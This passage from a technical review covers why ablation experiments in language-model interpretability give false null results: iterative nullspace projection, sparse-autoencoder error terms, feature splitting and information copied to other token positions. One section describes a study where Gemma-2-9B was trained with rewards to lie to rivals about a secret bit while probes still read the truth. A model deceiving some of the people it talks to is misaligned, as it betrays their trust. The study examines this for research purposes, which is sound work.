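If one ablation leaves a second copy of the information behind, the obvious remedy is to ablate again. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a procedure for this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), originally to remove gender and other sensitive attributes from text representations. INLP trains a linear probe and projects out its direction, then trains a second probe on what remains and projects out that direction too. It repeats this until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label. In the two-coordinate example, the first round deletes one copy of y, the second round deletes the other, and the third probe does no better than guessing.

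While the model runs, a researcher can delete the whole subspace spanned by the collected directions. Deleting many directions harms the model whatever they contain, so the experiment needs a control that deletes the same number of random directions.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to use INLP this way, to find out which grammatical information the language model BERT uses to predict words. Removing broad part-of-speech categories took out 264 directions and lowered prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 89.7%. A probe could detect where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, but removing that information left word prediction at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the model does not use phrase boundaries at this stage, and suggested that earlier layers might already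 have processed them. This null result is much better supported than one from removing a single direction, because they had checked that a probe could no longer beat guessing. But the result depends on BERT being able to see the word it was predicting. When they hid the word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while random removals lowered it by less than half a point.

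Jiang applied the same test to the models that had seemed unaffected by losing a single direction. The measure was relative loss, the drop in accuracy divided by the intact model's margin over guessing. On Parity, where guessing scores 50%, a model that falls from 98% to 64% has a relative loss of 0.71.

| Pretrained model on Parity | Loss from one probe direction | Loss from the INLP subspace | Loss from a random subspace of equal size |
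|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.036 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.0002 | 0.89 | 0.013 |

Ablating one direction suggests that the models barely need the parity information in these layers, but the INLP results suggest that they depend on it for most of their performance. Results for the small models were similar. On Parity and the permutation task, nine of the ten task-model combinations had relative losses between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.04 for random subspaces.

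The figures for the pretrained models are rough averages of four training runs each, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. The erasure was also incomplete. Jiang stopped after erasing 256 of the 768 dimensions, when refitted probes had fallen to chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs across Parity and Dyck. On Parity, the probes still averaged 0.54 for Pythia and 0.64 for Mamba, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds on those a complete erasure would cause.

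### When erasure removes too much

On Dyck, INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in every small model, out of only 128 dimensions. Deleting that many random directions reduced relative accuracy by up to 0.64, which left little room to detect a larger effect from the INLP directions. Jiang therefore compared the models at 32 directions. Deleting the INLP directions reduced the transformer's relative accuracy by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions. For one of the recurrent networks, the reductions were 0.57 and 0.28, which is weaker evidence.

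A control that does this much damage can itself produce a false null result. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. INLP used 779 projections to remove each word's grammatical role, although BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 8.7%, but the same number of random projections lowered it to 4.7%. The random control also did more damage than INLP for fine-grained parts of speech. Under the rule in *Amnesic Probing*, these results count as no evidence that BERT uses either property.

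Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried more selective methods. Mean projection takes the average activation for each class, subtracts the average for all the other classes, and projects out the resulting direction. It needs only one direction per class, which meant 12 to 45 in these experiments. In the two-coordinate example, the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the direction between them runs along both coordinates and one projection removes both copies. LEACE, a related method, has been proven to remove all linear information about the property.

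With mean projection, removing grammatical roles lowered word prediction from 94.1% to 79.5%, and removing fine-grained parts of speech lowered it to 65.4%. Random projections left word prediction at about 94% in both cases. BERT seems to use both properties, and INLP had done too much other damage to show it. The new methods left probes little better than guessing. After mean projection, probes for fine-grained parts of speech scored 16.7%, while always guessing the most common label would score 13.2%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one mean projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while disturbing the rest of the space less.

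Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also repeated a second control from *Amnesic Probing*, which gives the erased property back to the model as explicit labels and retrains the output step. If the erasure removed only that property, performance should recover. It recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE for all three properties, but only to 87% after INLP removed grammatical roles.

### A null result that counts for nothing

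*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes an erasure that failed its own check. The experiments use a game in which a model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its prompt and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, and found a direction in its activations that still perfectly separated the two values of the bit.

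Projecting out this direction changed nothing, and the model went on telling allies the truth. This does not show that the model doesn't use the direction, or that it doesn't use the truth, because the ablation failed its positive control. Jayabahu had specified before the run that a refitted probe had to score no more than 0.600, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The probe scored 1.000, so the information was still available after the ablation.

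Jayabahu then used INLP to remove up to eight directions, at two of the model's 42 layers, and refitted the probe each time:

| Directions removed | Refitted probe, layer 24 | Refitted probe, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

The model told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time throughout. At layer 24 the bit stayed almost fully readable. At layer 32 two of the scores just met the 0.600 limit, but that limit was generous. When Jayabahu shuffled the labels and refitted the probe, 95% of the resulting scores at layer 32 fell below about 0.58, so even a score of 0.591 was higher than chance would usually produce. No ablation at either layer had removed the bit, and Jayabahu calls the result "uninterpretable rather than negative".

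In another experiment in the same paper, replacing the whole activation at this token position with one from a conversation with an ally flipped the answers the model gave to rivals. The position therefore carries something the model uses, even though deleting up to eight directions there had almost no effect. The model could also have read the bit again from the prompt, since ablating this position leaves copies at other token positions intact.

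The amount of data used to find the directions matters too. Gemma's activations have 3,584 dimensions. When Jayabahu fitted INLP on fewer examples than that, removing two directions at layer 32 left the probe at 0.727. With 4,000 examples, the same step left it at 0.600.

### What a linear probe cannot see

Even if a refitted linear probe does no better than guessing, the activation may still contain the information in a nonlinear form. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and an activation's first coordinate is a random sign r and its second is r multiplied by y. Both coordinates average zero for either value of y. A standard linear probe such as logistic regression fits this data best with all its weights at zero, so INLP finds no direction to remove and stops without changing the activation. A later MLP layer can still recover y by computing whether the two signs agree.

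Real representations also keep information in this form. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling stereotypically male words from female ones from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network was still 85.0% accurate. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT can undo an erasure. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of its first seven layers, linear probes on later layers recovered most of it, scoring only 6 to 13 points lower than usual.

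This may explain the one case in Jiang's small models where a successful erasure did not hurt performance. In one of the four Mamba models trained on Parity, removing 23 directions from the last layer brought the refitted probe down to 0.514, but the model still solved the task. Only the output step comes after that layer, so the parity was presumably still present in a form that the linear probe missed.

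Research on nonlinear erasure has not yet settled the problem. Jiang cites earlier work in which one kind of nonlinear classifier could still recover a variable that had been erased against another kind. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a choice between linear methods, which are provable but incomplete, and nonlinear methods, which erase more in practice but offer few guarantees. It proposes an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) whose guarantees hold under stated conditions on the whole population of inputs. For now, a researcher can refit both a linear and a nonlinear probe, but even if both fail, the information may remain in a form neither can detect.

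### Readable is not the same as used

A refitted probe that succeeds shows that the information survived the ablation, but not that the model uses the surviving copy, since models carry plenty of information that they may never use. In *Amnesic Probing*, probe accuracy on a property had almost no correlation with how much removing that property hurt word prediction, though the comparison covered only six properties.

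Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B will call a statement true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features both by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Ablating features from both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and on 27% with 54. Ablating sets of the same size that were important only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random sets flipped 1%. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe could therefore have no effect because the model doesn't use those features, even if it does use the concept.

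Jayabahu found a similar mismatch by adding directions to the activations instead of removing them. In a version of Gemma instructed to lie to rivals, adding or subtracting different amounts of the direction that best identified the true bit only moved the rate of truthful answers between 37% and 52% on rival trials where the bit was 1. A direction fitted only on conversations with allies identified the true bit less well, but it moved the rate between 16% and 93%.

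The layer where a probe reads a variable most accurately can be the wrong layer to ablate. In Jiang's pretrained Mamba on Dyck, the probe was most accurate in the last layer, at 99.0%, but deleting its direction there reduced relative accuracy by only 0.7%. Deleting the probe direction four layers earlier reduced it by 46%. A researcher who ablated only the layer with the best probe would have reported a null result.

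## Could the effect run through the part a feature dictionary leaves out?

A researcher can ablate a single feature from a learned dictionary instead of a head, a layer or a probe direction. Tiwari and colleagues flipped some of Gemma's true-or-false answers this way. The dictionary describes an activation as a sum of features, and the ablation deletes one term from that sum. But the sum never matches the activation exactly. If the part it leaves out also carries the concept, the model can still use the concept after the ablation.

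### Features plus an error term

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. For each feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation x, adds a constant, and sets weak results to zero. The outcome is the feature's strength, f_i. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, d_i, and adds the products to a fixed vector b. Training pushes this total towards x while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero, so only a few of the dictionary's thousands or millions of features are active at once. The error term e is whatever the total misses, which makes the following equation exact by definition:

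x = Σ f_i d_i + b + e.

A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore describe steps in a computation, whereas an autoencoder's features describe the contents of one activation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a transcoder, e is the part of the MLP output that the features do not predict.

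### Keeping or dropping the error term

Write x̂ for the reconstruction Σ f_i d_i + b. To ablate feature j, a researcher encodes x, sets f_j to zero and decodes the rest, which gives x̂ − f_j d_j. Adding the original error term back gives

x′ = x̂ − f_j d_j + e = x − f_j d_j.

Tiwari and colleagues used this method, as did Guo, Li and Chen (2026) in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* The method removes exactly the feature's contribution and leaves all of e in place, including any information e contains about the concept.

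Leaving out the error term gives x″ = x̂ − f_j d_j. This removes both f_j d_j and e from the intact activation, so damage from losing e can look like an effect of the feature. In one set of experiments, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by also dropping e from the baseline run. The two runs then differ only in f_j d_j, but because both lack e, comparing them can't show how the feature works alongside it.

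Suppose a later neuron fires when its input exceeds 1.0, and that the feature supplies 1.0 and the error term 1.5.

| Run | From the feature | From the error term | Total input | Does the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Feature ablated, error kept | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Feature kept, error dropped | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | No |
| Feature ablated, error dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

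If the researcher keeps the error term, the neuron fires with or without the feature, so the ablation gives a null result even though the feature supplied 40% of the input. Dropping the error term from both runs also gives a null result, but only because the neuron is already silent before the feature is ablated. Comparing the intact run with the run that lacks both the error term and the feature does show a change, but dropping the error term alone would have caused it.

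If the feature supplied 1.2 instead of 1.0, dropping the error term from both runs would reveal the feature's effect, because the neuron would fire at 1.2 and not at 0. Keeping the error term would still give a null result. A paper that reports a feature ablation therefore has to specify whether it kept or dropped e.

Measuring the size of the neuron's output can help too. If the output grows with the amount by which the input exceeds the threshold, ablating the feature while keeping the error term lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5. Refitting a probe to x′, as in the check for surviving copies, would show whether the concept is still readable after the ablation.

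The error term can also contain part of the ablated feature. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the strengths during training tend to underestimate them, a bias called shrinkage. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) refitted the strengths in such an autoencoder, trained on a toy model, and they rose by 22.5%. The original strengths captured about 1/1.225, or 82%, of the features' signal, so subtracting f_j d_j would leave the other 18% in e. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and needs no penalty, showed almost no shrinkage. Projecting out the whole direction d_j would remove the leftover signal, but also whatever other features contribute along d_j.

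### How much do dictionaries miss?

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error terms of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They found that a linear function of the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder, and 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. They inferred that the dictionaries were missing large linear subspaces, where unlearned features could lie.

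Bigger dictionaries only partly fixed this, and they mostly did poorly on the same pieces of text as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear function could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, if the number of active features was held fixed. Both this part and the linearly predictable part raised the model's loss, each roughly in proportion to its size.

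Feature dictionaries leave out some ordinary but uncommon concepts. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, mention that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. A researcher would have had no feature to ablate for the other boroughs. O'Neill and colleagues found that autoencoders trained only on medical text explained 15% to 20% more of the variance on such text than general-purpose ones did, and left less error that could be predicted linearly. A null result from a general-purpose dictionary is therefore weaker evidence when the prompts come from a specialised field.

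Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of about 11.5% for an 18-layer research model, using 10 million features, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million. If these are shares of squared length, as is usual, Haiku's error vector is nearly half as long as the MLP output (√0.217 ≈ 0.47). When the features replaced the smaller model's MLP outputs with no correction for error, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts, though the test set excluded the easiest prompts.

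Ameisen and colleagues explain a model's response to a single prompt with an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the output. They add the errors back as constants, so each error appears as a node that affects other nodes but has no inputs of its own. In one example graph, 80% of the weighted input to the nodes came from features or prompt tokens, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. The other 39% began at error nodes.

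The share left out can be much larger on unusual text. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the features behind Haiku's refusal came from. Ablating every visible feature at those words might have changed nothing, because the information could have passed through the error nodes.

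Holding the errors constant can also preserve the feature's influence despite the ablation, because an error recorded at a later layer of the intact run still contains whatever depended on the feature. Ameisen and colleagues don't rely on the graph alone. They also change features in the original model, where they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal strengths because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. In a prompt where the model completes an acronym with "DAG", reversing the sign of a feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect, but setting it to −5 times its normal strength had a visible one.

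They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. In the neuron example, reversing the feature's sign would give −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5 and silence the neuron. This would show that the neuron responds to the feature's direction, but not that it needed the feature, because the reversed feature would cancel part of the error term.

### Ablating the error terms

The most direct way to find out whether error terms matter is to ablate them. Marks and colleagues did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) for subject-verb agreement, where a model has to choose between forms such as "has" and "have". Their circuit was a small set of features and error terms that should account for the behaviour. They ablated everything outside the circuit, then tested what happened when they also removed its error terms.

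Removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted performance, while removing only the attention and MLP error terms did less harm. One likely reason is that a residual-stream error term can contain information from all earlier layers, whereas an MLP error term contains only what is missing from one layer's output. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different way of choosing the circuit, but it used the same Pythia model and dictionaries, so it is weak evidence about other models.

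In a preliminary replication on Gemma-2 2B, researchers found the same contrast and tried to trace where the information went. They describe their results as partial. When they ablated the residual-stream error terms at the last token position in all but the final two layers, the model kept only 13% of its score above the level of a fully ablated model. Restoring 25 features at around layers 18 and 19 to their intact values raised this to between 75% and 85%. The error terms in earlier layers may therefore supply information that only later shows up as dictionary features. If so, ablating an early feature for a plural subject could have no effect because the error term carries the same information forward. The researchers caution that there may be other routes, and they used only prompts on which the model was fairly confident because their scores were unstable on the rest.

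Removing error terms may push later layers into unfamiliar states, so a collapse after the removal doesn't prove that the terms carry information about the task. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work in which replacing activations with their reconstructions hurt a model more than random changes of the same size. The gap disappeared when other researchers used differences between pairs of real activations as the random changes. Error terms therefore seem to lie along directions the model is normally sensitive to, but removing them is probably not unusually harmful.

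Ablating features can still disrupt a model's behavior when the error terms are left in place. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that ablating only a few features eliminated the model's performance on agreement, even with every error term present. The model needed the error terms for that task, but they were not enough on their own.

### One concept, several features

A copy of the concept can also survive in the dictionary's other features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew, which researchers call feature splitting.

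Split features can mask one another's effects, as the two heads with one reader did. If three features each supply 1.0 to the neuron and the error term supplies nothing, ablating any one leaves 2.0 and the neuron still fires, but ablating all three silences it. This null result is easier to investigate than one caused by the error term, because the researcher can find related features and ablate them together. Ameisen and colleagues did this with three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and all promote the same later features. They grouped features by hand because no automatic method handled all their cases.

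A feature can also be inactive on inputs that fit its label. In feature absorption, a more specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Ablating it on a sentence about New York does nothing, because its strength there is already zero and x − 0 · d_j = x.

Bal measured a similar failure in the toy model, where the true concepts are known. For 22 concepts, a dictionary feature pointed in almost exactly the right direction. In a badly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 features never became active when their concept was present, compared with 2 of the 22 in a well-trained one.

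The remaining failures occurred because the toy model had stored some pairs of concepts as opposite directions on the same line. The usual matching score ignores sign, so one feature can match both concepts. But a feature's strength cannot be negative, so the feature becomes active for only one of them. Ablating it has no effect on the other concept, even though adding or subtracting its direction can steer the model's output for that concept. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, Bal found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the 7 matched features was inactive for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models, but anyone can check for it by reporting how often and how strongly a feature was active on the test prompts.

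### Choosing which features to ablate

Researchers can't ablate every combination of features, so they usually rank the features first, and the ranking can mislead them. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. One method ranked features by how they correlated with the model's answers across prompts. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though ablating the top feature changed the activation four times as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, but they also found more generally that ranking features by gradient estimates produced sets with larger ablation effects on new prompts than ranking them by correlation.

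*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a recurrent model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Ablating autoencoder features reduced performance by about 3%, more than ablating probe directions did, but removing the top-ranked features was no worse than removing random ones. Interventions on the model's whole internal state had the largest effects. The comparison with random features is a null result for the ranking, and perhaps for the dictionary, but the state as a whole clearly matters.

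### Testing 405 features

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested many features at once, in two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Its autoencoders recovered 93% to 99% of the variance in the activations. The study labelled each feature with the next token most overrepresented when the feature was active. It called this overrepresentation enrichment and selected the 150 most enriched features in each layer. It then subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream and left the error term in place.

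A feature counted as supported if, after ablation, the loss on its token rose, and rose by at least 1.96 standard errors more than the loss elsewhere. Of the 600 selected features, 191 had tokens too rare in the test text and 4 had no suitable matched control. Ablation supported 45% of the remaining 405, but only 0.5% of matched controls, which had similar activity but different labels. Enrichment is therefore informative about what a feature does, and the test seldom gives false positives. Counting the 191 features with rare tokens as unsupported would have turned missing data into apparent null results and lowered the rate from 45% to 31%.

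The meaning of the other null results depends on the layer, because the gradient directions used as positive controls worked much better in some layers than in others.

| Model and layer | Enriched features supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
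| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |

In layer 8 of Pythia-160M, the test detected every positive control, so a feature that failed there probably lacks an effect as strong and specific as a gradient direction's. In layer 8 of Pythia-410M, it detected only 7%. In most of the cases it missed, ablating the gradient direction hurt predictions of the token less than other predictions. The test still supported 42% of the enriched features in this layer, against 2% of matched controls, so the positive results there remain credible, but we can learn little about the features from the null results.

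Of the 222 features that ablation did not support, 100 promoted their token when the study activated them where they are normally inactive. The study does not establish whether the model compensated for their removal through the error term, other features or in some other way.

### When feature ablations are decisive

Ablating dictionary features can still be useful. Hoang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on tasks in which the model has to pick up a pattern from the prompt. In one, the prompt pairs sets of trigger words with labels, for example "produce" and "smell" with "find", and the model has to give the right label when a set appears among unrelated words. Hoang and colleagues looked for features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and stayed active across different versions of the task, and found nine in a TopK dictionary of about 65,000 features.

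Ablating these nine features at the last token position, with the original error term added back, lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Accuracy started at 100% because the test used only examples that the intact model had answered correctly. Ablating random sets of nine features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average across 20 such sets. This is strong evidence that the model needed the nine features as a group. The error term and all the other features were still present, but together they could not make up for the loss.

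Hoang and colleagues repeated the experiment on four tasks with three dictionaries that differ in how training keeps most features inactive. The table gives the accuracy after ablating the selected features, with the number of features in brackets.

| Task | ReLU dictionary | TopK dictionary | Matryoshka dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word from a repeated sequence | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
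| Labelling sets of trigger words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Applying rules about invented words | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translating words | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

In all 12 cases, the selected features mattered more than random ones. For copying with the ReLU dictionary, though, the difference was small, with an accuracy of 95.7% after ablating the selected features and 98.3% after ablating random ones. With either of the other two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model, ablating four or five features lowered accuracy by more than a third. A researcher with only the ReLU dictionary might have concluded that the model hardly relies on any copying features at this layer.

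The model's computation is the same in every column, but each dictionary divides the activation differently between the selected features, the other features and the error term. Hoang and colleagues did not measure how much of the copying signal each part of the ReLU dictionary's description contained. Ablating its remaining features and its error term, separately and together with the five selected features, would help locate the signal their ablation missed.

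## Had the information already been written to other token positions?

Hoang and colleagues ablated their features only at the last token position, and the model failed. Ablating a single position is often not enough, because the model may already have copied the information to another position, or computed the answer and stored that instead.

### How a copy outlives an ablation

In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention. Information that a later position reads from an earlier one is added to the later position's residual stream, and so enters the keys and values computed there at higher layers. Changing the original at a later layer does not change this copy.

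Suppose a prompt gives the status of an order at position 10. At layer 8, the model copies the status to the full stop at position 40. At layer 23, it copies the status from there to the last position, 100, and answers. Deleting the status from position 10 at layer 15 does not change the answer, because position 40 already has a copy. Deleting it from position 100 at layer 15 has no effect either, because it has not arrived there yet. Deleting it from position 10 at layer 5, or from position 40 at layer 15, does change the answer. A researcher who tried only the first two ablations would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the order's status.

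Where in the sequence the ablation begins also matters. A model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, which fills the KV cache. It then generates its reply one token at a time, reading from the cache. An ablation that begins with the first generated token leaves intact every copy of the information made during prefill.

### Attention knockout and other early evidence

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout, which cuts these routes by setting the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity in every head, so that the attention weight is zero. They used it to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is Apple). Because information blocked at one layer can cross at the next, they blocked windows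 of nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

Blocking the last position from reading the subject, "Beats Music", reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking it from reading the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%. The effect of blocking the subject peaked in later layers, so the same knockout applied to the wrong layers could have shown little effect.

A knockout of this kind also measures only the effect of direct attention. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) blocked attention to the subject from the words between it and the end of the prompt, and found that these words normally pick up some information about the subject. That information can therefore reach the last position through these words, even if the last position doesn't attend to the subject.

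Information can also be stored at an unexpected position. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) gave a 370-million-parameter Mamba model sentences that introduce three people, say that two of them gave something away, and stop where the third person's name should follow. They resample-ablated each layer at each position, which pointed to layers 0 and 39. Further ablations suggested that layer 39 shifts each name one position forward before storing it in the model's running memory. Someone who ablated what enters that memory at the name's own position would probably have missed this information.

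They also looked for the layers that move information between positions. They resample-ablated every layer's inputs from earlier positions, then restored them one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39, but 82% of the sets did not include layer 0. Since deleting layer 0's whole output ruined performance, that layer seems to operate mostly within each position.

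### Replacing a fact after the model has read it

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) shows how much a late intervention can miss. In its running example, the prompt contains a rule that lets the model cancel an order only if its status is "pending", and a field that gives the status. If the status changes from "pending" to "shipped", the model should refuse instead of cancelling the order. The paper also reproduces a full prompt of the same form, in which the field is a customer's account role and takes up two of about 958 tokens.

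Li compares four versions of the cache and measures which action the model favours. Let m be the strength of its preference for the new action over the old one. Then

decision recovery = (m(edited cache) − m(stale cache)) / (m(clean run) − m(stale cache)),

so 0 means that the model acts on the old value and 1 means that it acts on the new one as fully as if it had read it from the start.

| Cache state | Entries for the field | Entries after the field | Decision recovery, Llama-3.1-8B |
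|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Old value | Computed from old value | 0 by definition |
| Field only | New value | Computed from old value | −0.028 |
| Full downstream | New value | Recomputed from new value | 1.0 |
| Oracle (a clean run) | New value | Computed from new value | 1 by definition |

Positions before the field cannot depend on it, so recomputing everything after it is equivalent to a clean run. The 1.0 result therefore mostly confirms that the procedure works. The main finding is the −0.028 result, which shows that the model still acted on the old status even though the cache contained the new one.

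To find where the decision was stored, Li transplanted cache entries from the clean run at one later position at a time. The eight positions with the largest effects together recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision in three models, while eight random later positions recovered at most 0.035. In one prompt Li examined closely, the influential positions were punctuation at the ends of rules and tokens in the final instruction. The decision was less concentrated in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, where eight random positions recovered 0.48 and 0.53 on the cancel-or-refuse task, compared with about 0.95 for the eight selected positions.

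The later positions stored a conclusion drawn from the field and the rule together, not just copies of the status. Li tested this by leaving the field unchanged and altering one token in the rule, which reversed the correct action. Transplanting the entries after the altered token carried over the whole reversal (0.998 to 1.009), while transplanting the altered token's own entries carried over none of it.

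A probe could read this conclusion at a later position at a relative depth of 0.31 to 0.39, where 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last. The answer at the final position did not settle until 0.73 to 0.77. In Llama, which has 32 layers, these depths are roughly layers 10 and 23. Ablating the field from layer 15 onward would probably come too late, even though the answer had not yet settled.

Attention heads can also look unimportant because of where a researcher tests them. Patching the 12 most influential heads at the final position recovered 0.72 to 0.82 of the decision in four models. When Li patched the heads that write the conclusion onto later positions, using only the single most influential position, this recovered just 0.08 to 0.28. Li attributes the low figures to these heads writing to many positions. Ablating one of them at one position could easily produce a null result.

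Nearly all these experiments replace cached values with values from another run rather than removing them. The field-only edit closely resembles a resample ablation of the field that starts after prefill, and its near-zero effect is a misleading null result. Changing the field before prefill reverses the decision, so the field does determine it, but by the time of the edit the model no longer needs to read the field. The edit also creates a contradictory cache, with a new status next to a conclusion drawn from the old one, so it cannot show what the model would do if the status were missing.

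### Hiding a fact early or late

In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed the information at two different times. In one example, a prompt says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, then changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. A historical question asks who employed the creator according to the earlier records, so answering it requires the old record about the creator.

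In the late version, Zhou and colleagues let the model process all the text before the question, then blocked attention to the old record from the question onward. In the early version, they also recomputed all the text after the old record with the record hidden, keeping every token at its original position. The table shows accuracy on 600 historical questions.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Old record hidden late | Old record hidden early |
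|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% |

Hiding the record late lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 25.5 when it was hidden early. An experimenter with a small sample could have mistaken the late result for a null. The models kept some accuracy even when the record was hidden early, perhaps because the answer still appeared elsewhere in the text in 520 of the 600 cases and only the link to it was missing.

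### When the model goes back to the source

Models do not always copy information to later token positions before they need it. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested prompts that state a fact, such as that a dog's name is Pepper, and then ask for it. Jumle ran the same prompts with a different name and transplanted activations between the two runs. Transplanting the activation at the name's position switched the answer completely in all but the late layers, while transplanting the one at "dog" in the question had no effect on the answer. The model evidently read the name in the late layers, from the position where the prompt had stated it.

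Even here, blocking the final position's attention to the name removed only 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, and it did so only when the block covered layers 23 to 27. Jumle attributes the remaining benefit to other positions that relay the name. The experiment covered only seven facts and two small models, and the knockout was run on only one of the models.

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) likewise finds that the words around a person's name usually do not store the name. When attention to the name was blocked, the model mostly gave a wrong name or none. In some cases, a short, accurate description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", could store the name.

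Li's results suggest one reason for the difference. When the model only had to look up an attribute from the prompt, replacing the field's entries recovered 0.25 to 0.63 of the change, compared with almost nothing when it had to draw a conclusion. Models may return to the source for facts they can repeat, but work out conclusions in advance and store them. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of tasks.

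A stored copy may also go unused. In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) used prompts in which one line says that register S is online and a later line says that register M mirrors S. They hid the first line after prefill and asked about M. Among the pairs of prompts in which changing the hidden value changed Qwen3-8B's answer, the answer matched the hidden value 99 times and never contradicted it.

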